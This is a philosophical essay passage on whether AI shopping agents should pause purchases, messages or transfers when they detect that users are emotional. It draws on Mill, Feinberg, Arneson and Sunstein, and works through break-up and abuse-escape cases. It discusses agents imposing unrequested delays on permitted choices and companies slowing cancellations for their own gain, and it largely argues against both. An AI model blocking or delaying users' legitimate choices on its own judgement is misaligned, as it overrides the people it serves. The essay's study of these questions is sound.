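Some critics think the principle permits too much interference, and others think it permits too little. *Mill versus Paternalism* calls it a "very severe hedging" of the absolute ban that Mill intended. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the philosopher Richard Arneson points out that a hard antipaternalist would protect any uncoerced choice by a competent adult, however hasty, just as a nation may base its policies on delusions without losing its sovereignty. Arneson leans the other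 way, because some people ruin their lives through a series of careful, voluntary choices, while others live well without deliberating much. If that is right, voluntariness matters, but it can't settle by itself whether an agent should step in.

### Asymmetric paternalism

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, weigh costs and benefits instead. George Loewenstein, who developed the theory of visceral factors, was one of the five researchers. They call a policy asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make errors and costs careful choosers little or nothing. Cooling-off periods are among their examples. A policy is worthwhile if

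pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0,

where p is the share of people who make the error, B is the benefit to each of them, C is the cost to each careful chooser, I is the cost of running the policy and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits.

In the earlier example of a £100 loss, where C was 50p, pausing everyone lost an average of 30p per pause, while pausing only flagged users gained about £1. The policy therefore passes the test only with a detector, and only if the detector costs less than £1 per pause to run. That figure should include a monetary value for the loss of privacy of everyone whose requests the agent reads.

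*Libertarian Welfarism* (Korobkin, 2009) explains why paternalistic rules usually harm many people even if they help many others. A government can't practically write a separate rule for each car buyer, so a regulation requiring airbags has to apply to all car sales or none. This limit is weaker for an agent that detects users' states, because it can treat two users differently, or the same user differently on two evenings.

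It doesn't remove the problem, though. Dworkin calls paternalism "pure" when it restricts only the people it protects, and "impure" when it also restricts others. A perfect detector would make the agent's paternalism pure. With the detector in the example, it is still quite impure, because the detector causes 99,000 unnecessary pauses, though that is a tenth of the number uniform friction would cause.

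Adding up costs this way also treats autonomy as one small item in C. Someone who thinks adults have a right to decide for themselves won't accept valuing that right at 50p. Arneson replies that even an important right can be infringed in a small way, and that it would be fanatical to refuse a small infringement whatever the consequences. This argument fits a ten-minute delay before an irreversible transfer well. It fits a delay before every late-night purchase less well, because those infringements add up and most of them protect nobody.

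### The calm self and the aroused self

All these arguments are easier to make if the user's calm judgement is the true one. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) calls the costs that people impose on their future selves "internalities". A user creates one by buying a guitar tonight and leaving too little money for food next week. But in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman deny that behavioural economics has shown which of a person's conflicting preferences are the true ones. Whitman has also argued that cautious plans can also do harm, by depriving a later self of something that self would have valued more.

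The hot-cold empathy gap supports their objection, because calm people also mispredict what they will want when aroused. Suppose a user enthusiastically buys a £60 concert ticket at 1 a.m., thinks it a waste of money over breakfast, and then has one of the best evenings of the year. An agent that asked again at breakfast would have got the wrong answer because the user, despite having thought for longer, had forgotten how much the music mattered to them.

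A user's regret the next morning doesn't settle whether the agent should have intervened. According to Arneson, Feinberg's view gives authority to the present self. If young adults voluntarily take up smoking because they care more about style than health, their later regret gives a soft paternalist no reason to stop them. William Talbott (2010), in *The Most Reliable Judgment Standard for Soft Legal Paternalism*, proposes a different test, which permits interference if it is reasonable to believe that the person will or would come to endorse it unequivocally. The two tests can disagree about a user who knowingly spends too much at 1 a.m. and would be grateful in the morning if the agent had refused. Talbott's test could permit the refusal because of that gratitude, but Feinberg's view would not if the choice was voluntary enough when the user made it.

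Talbott's test is easier to apply to an agent, which can ask users about past pauses, but the test can make pauses look better than they were. A user who never receives the concert ticket won't find out how good the evening would have been, and she may wholeheartedly endorse the pause for that reason.

Defenders of a pause can make a good argument without assuming that the calm self is always right. If the guitar will still be for sale tomorrow, the user can wait and still buy it, but can't undo a non-refundable purchase. Waiting delays ownership by a few hours and could prevent a $900 loss. This argument applies only to goods that stay available, so it fails for tonight's last train or an evening whose appeal is its spontaneity.

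### Good reasons in anger and grief

Anger can also help people act on reasons they already have. An employee whose manager has humiliated her for months may resign only on the night she is furious enough. By morning she may be calmer but more afraid, and withdraw her resignation for the wrong reason. Grief can show someone what matters to them, as when a man books an expensive flight to sit with his dying father. In both cases the agent would correctly detect the emotion but wrongly conclude that it should slow the person down.

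A delay may make the employee lose the courage to resign, even if her reasons will often still seem good the next day. It is better to use the pause to tell her something she may not know. The agent could save her resignation letter, point out that her contract pays a bonus on Friday, and send the letter at once if she still wants to go. She can then resign while she is still angry or choose to wait for the bonus.

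Arneson describes people for whom haste is part of their character. Someone who impetuously decides to race a car on a foggy road may identify with being impetuous and stand by the decision even if it turns out badly, so it would be odd to call the decision alien to him. This is a serious problem for any agent that assumes a user's real preferences are the cautious ones. A personal baseline could at least show that a user always buys things impulsively, but not whether he is happy about it.

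### The insult of being judged unfit

Even a harmless ten-minute wait can offend users if only some of them face it, because it shows that the agent doubts their judgement. A rule that delays every payment above $500 doesn't imply this. With the detector in the earlier example, the agent's doubts would usually be mistaken.

Mill's remarks about pubs weaken the contrast, because a universal rule can be insulting too if everyone knows which group prompted it. The agent can reduce the offence by citing facts instead of judging the user, but some will remain, since an adult may dislike explaining herself to software however politely it asks. The insult largely disappears when users have chosen the pause themselves, because the agent is then carrying out their decision.

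### What the company knows and wants

Rizzo and Whitman emphasise that a paternalist needs to know more than that people buy too much when tired. The paternalist also has to know how much they overspend, how much this varies from person to person, and what people are already doing about it. For example, a user may have moved most of her money to a savings account so that she can shop freely with the rest. If an agent then adds a pause because she "overspends" at night, it corrects a problem she has already solved.

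Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, is more optimistic about AI "choice engines", systems that help people choose. He argues that they can correct for missing information and biases while preserving autonomy and respecting people's dignity. In a 2024 article, he also insists on a high degree of personalisation and freedom of choice, because different consumers care about different things. An agent that has seen the savings transfers may know more than a regulator writing one rule for a whole country. But in the one patient researchers have studied, they could learn almost nothing about mood from bank records, so an agent may know much less about when a user is making a mistake than about what she buys.

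The company may also slow users down for its own benefit. Sunstein warns that self-interested actors could use choice engines to exploit people's biases, and Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026), in *Algorithmic Harm*, argue that greater personalisation accounts for much of both the benefit and the harm that algorithms bring to consumers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the engines might show behavioural biases themselves. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias similarly objected that Camerer and colleagues' case works for "a government run by angels" and pays too little attention to the incentives of those who make the rules. A subscription company's agent, for example, might let an emotional user sign up at midnight but hold an equally emotional cancellation until morning, in the name of protecting the user.

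Mill called drink sellers' interest in promoting drunkenness a real evil that justified some restrictions on them. Such motives are a reason to regulate companies. Removing all pauses would not be neutral either, since sellers chose one-click buying because it raises sales. An auditor could test for self-serving pauses by comparing how often the agent delays purchases, cancellations and orders from rival shops at the same level of suspicion about the user's state. If it delays cancellations more often than purchases, the company would have to explain why.

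Another worry is that mild measures lead to stronger ones. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, paternalism in popular books often resembles friendly advice, while proposals in the academic articles range from mild to "downright intrusive". Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, but also that very strong evidence might lead the nudge's supporters to favour a mandate or ban. There is evidence that strong for seat belts but not for pauses by shopping agents, so nobody can yet justify a compulsory pause on those grounds.

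### The burden on people with a diagnosis

Detectors make more errors about some groups than others, so users with bipolar disorder or a tremor may face many more needless pauses. Each pause can also remind them of their condition. If a woman with bipolar disorder has been well for years, buying a bicycle while in an ordinary good mood may still trigger a pause, and she may start to hide her good moods from the agent.

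But leaving everyone alone also burdens people unequally. Arneson points out that people differ greatly in their ability to choose well, through no fault of their own, and he thinks philosophers who ignore this make the case against paternalism look stronger than it is. Many of the people who told Money and Mental Health about their crisis spending wanted more friction, but they wanted to set it themselves. Letting them do so seems the right way to reconcile the two concerns. The agent should offer everyone the same controls and shouldn't turn them on because it has inferred a diagnosis.

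### A break-up at 1 a.m.

Suppose a user's boyfriend leaves her one evening. At 1 a.m. she tells her agent and asks it to send him a long message, book a £900 non-refundable flight to visit her sister, and buy a pair of £40 shoes. The agent can tell she is upset without a detector, but it still needs some idea of whether she would want these things when calmer, so p now means the chance that a request is a mistake she would want to avoid. Assume that p is 10% for the shoes and the flight and, as before, that a brief pause prevents one loss in five and costs her £0.50.

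If she can return the shoes for £5 in postage, a pause saves an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × £5, or 10p, which is less than the pause costs. Under every position discussed so far, including Feinberg's, the agent could buy them, because the choice isn't dangerous.

For the flight, a brief pause saves an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × £900, or £18, so it is well worth asking whether she knows that the ticket is non-refundable. If there is a one in three chance that the fare rises by £60 before morning, an overnight hold costs another £20 on average. The hold is worthwhile only if it prevents more losses than a brief pause does. If it prevented half of them, it would save £45 and cost £20.50. A refundable fare would probably be better than either, even if it costs a little more.

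If a woman asks an agent to book a flight to visit her sister after a break-up, Mill would have the agent warn her and then book it, unless grief had made her unable to reflect. Feinberg's view allows more delay for a large, irreversible loss, but calm people also visit their sisters after a break-up. A flight to her ex-boyfriend's new address would seem more suspicious. But if the agent treats the two destinations differently, it comes close to judging whether her choice is wise, which Feinberg wanted to avoid.

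The message costs no money, and she can't take it back. If it threatens the boyfriend, the agent can refuse to send it, which isn't paternalism because the refusal protects someone else. If it is only sad or pleading, the decision is hers. People also write to former partners when calm, and even a late-night confession can turn out well, as Anderson's did. A friend might tell her to sleep on it, but she could ignore the advice. The agent has more power because it controls whether the message is sent, so it should read the message back to her, offer to save it, and send it if she confirms.

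### Leaving an abusive partner

Another user leaves home at 1 a.m. while her violent partner is asleep. She types quickly and makes many errors. She asks for a taxi, a hotel in another town and a transfer of £2,000 to an account she opened last week. The hour, the spending, the language and the typing are all unusual for her, and the transfer to a new account looks like a scam. A detector that combined these signals would be very confident that her state was abnormal.

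It would be correct, because she is terrified. A more accurate detector wouldn't help, because the mistake is assuming that a frightened person should wait. Feinberg's position handles this case well if the agent applies it properly. Fear may make her choice less than fully voluntary, but leaving isn't the dangerous option, and even a nonvoluntary choice deserves protection when it is safe. Mill's bystander would be pulling her back towards her attacker. Asymmetric paternalism doesn't justify the delay either, because it allows only a small burden on people who are choosing well, and the burden here isn't small.

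Rare cases like hers can change the calculation for everyone. Suppose one in 10,000 flagged travel bookings comes from someone in danger, and delaying her does harm equivalent to £100,000. This adds £10 to the average cost of a pause, raising it from £0.50 to £10.50. For a £100 loss, the agent should then pause only users who are at least 52.5% likely to be impaired, up from 2.5%. The figures are invented, and putting a price on violence is crude, but they show why an agent shouldn't delay taxis, hotels or calls for help on ordinary suspicion. It could still pause a guitar purchase, because someone escaping danger is unlikely to need one.

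Some safeguards that help other users could endanger a woman trying to leave an abusive partner. If the agent asks a trusted contact to approve unusual spending, that contact may be her partner, whom she named years ago or who set up the agent himself. A warning that mentions "unusual travel" may appear on a tablet they share. He may also have suggested the spending cap. The agent should therefore keep such alerts off shared devices and exempt emergency travel from every cap and approval rule.

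The transfer is harder to judge, because a scam victim might make almost the same request. The agent can book the taxi and hotel immediately and, before making the transfer, ask her privately whether anyone is telling her to move the money. A coached victim may lie, and the bank may still delay the payment under its own fraud rules.

### Four designs compared

A developer can impose a pause, turn it on by default, or apply it only to users who chose it in advance. Any of these can include an instant override, which lets the user proceed at once. The table shows what each position seems to permit.

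| Design | Mill | Feinberg | Camerer and colleagues | Hard antipaternalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, no override | Only if the user can't reflect | Briefly, for dangerous and apparently nonvoluntary choices | Only if the cost to careful users is tiny | No |
| On by default, can be turned off in settings | A warning is fine, a hold is doubtful | Yes, for serious risks | Yes, if turning it off is easy | Only as advice |
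| Chosen in advance | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the choice was free |
| Instant override | Yes, much like a warning | Yes | Yes, the cost is small | Mostly, though repeated questions may annoy |

The imposed pause is the worst option in both cases. It could delay the grieving user's flight booking while the fare rises, and it could trap the user who is trying to escape. It is probably best used when someone is sending a very large sum to a stranger and there are signs of fraud, because the user may be acting on false information. That case is closest to Mill's example of the man who doesn't know that the bridge he is about to cross is unsafe.

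Turning the pause on by default helps people who don't expect to become impulsive or impaired and so wouldn't look for the setting. The alternative is to make every new user decide, but Sunstein points out in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often don't want to choose, and that making them do so uses up limited attention. However, turning the pause on by default also turns on the monitoring it relies on, and a default doesn't provide the explicit consent that European law generally requires for inferring a health condition. Asking a question by default before large, irreversible purchases avoids this problem because it depends only on the purchase.

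Choosing in advance answers the most objections, since the user decides which nights are risky and accepts the delay. But it doesn't fully settle who has authority when, at 1 a.m., the same user may sincerely say she has changed her mind. On Arneson's reading, Feinberg let people bind their future selves by voluntary commitments. Mill set a limit, arguing that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery, because he would give up all his later freedom. A hold that expires at 9 a.m. is far from that limit, while a spending cap that the user couldn't lift for a year would be closer. British gambling sites take a middle course by letting customers lower their deposit limits immediately but making them wait at least 24 hours to raise them.

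An instant override protects the user who is escaping, provided it takes one tap and requires no explanation. It also weakens the pause for the people it is meant to help, because the grieving user can book her flight without thinking. This seems acceptable for travel, messages and shelter, since delaying someone who is escaping could do much more harm than allowing a hasty booking. For other purchases, users could choose in advance how hard the override is, for example one tap for groceries and an overnight wait for guitars.

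*Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute reply to Sunstein, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine "is that it works". A user whose agent is usually right may gradually stop overriding it, even though they still can. Developers could check whether override rates fall even for pauses that users later call mistaken. If they do, the agent should pause less often or ask the user to renew the arrangement, preferably when the user is calm.
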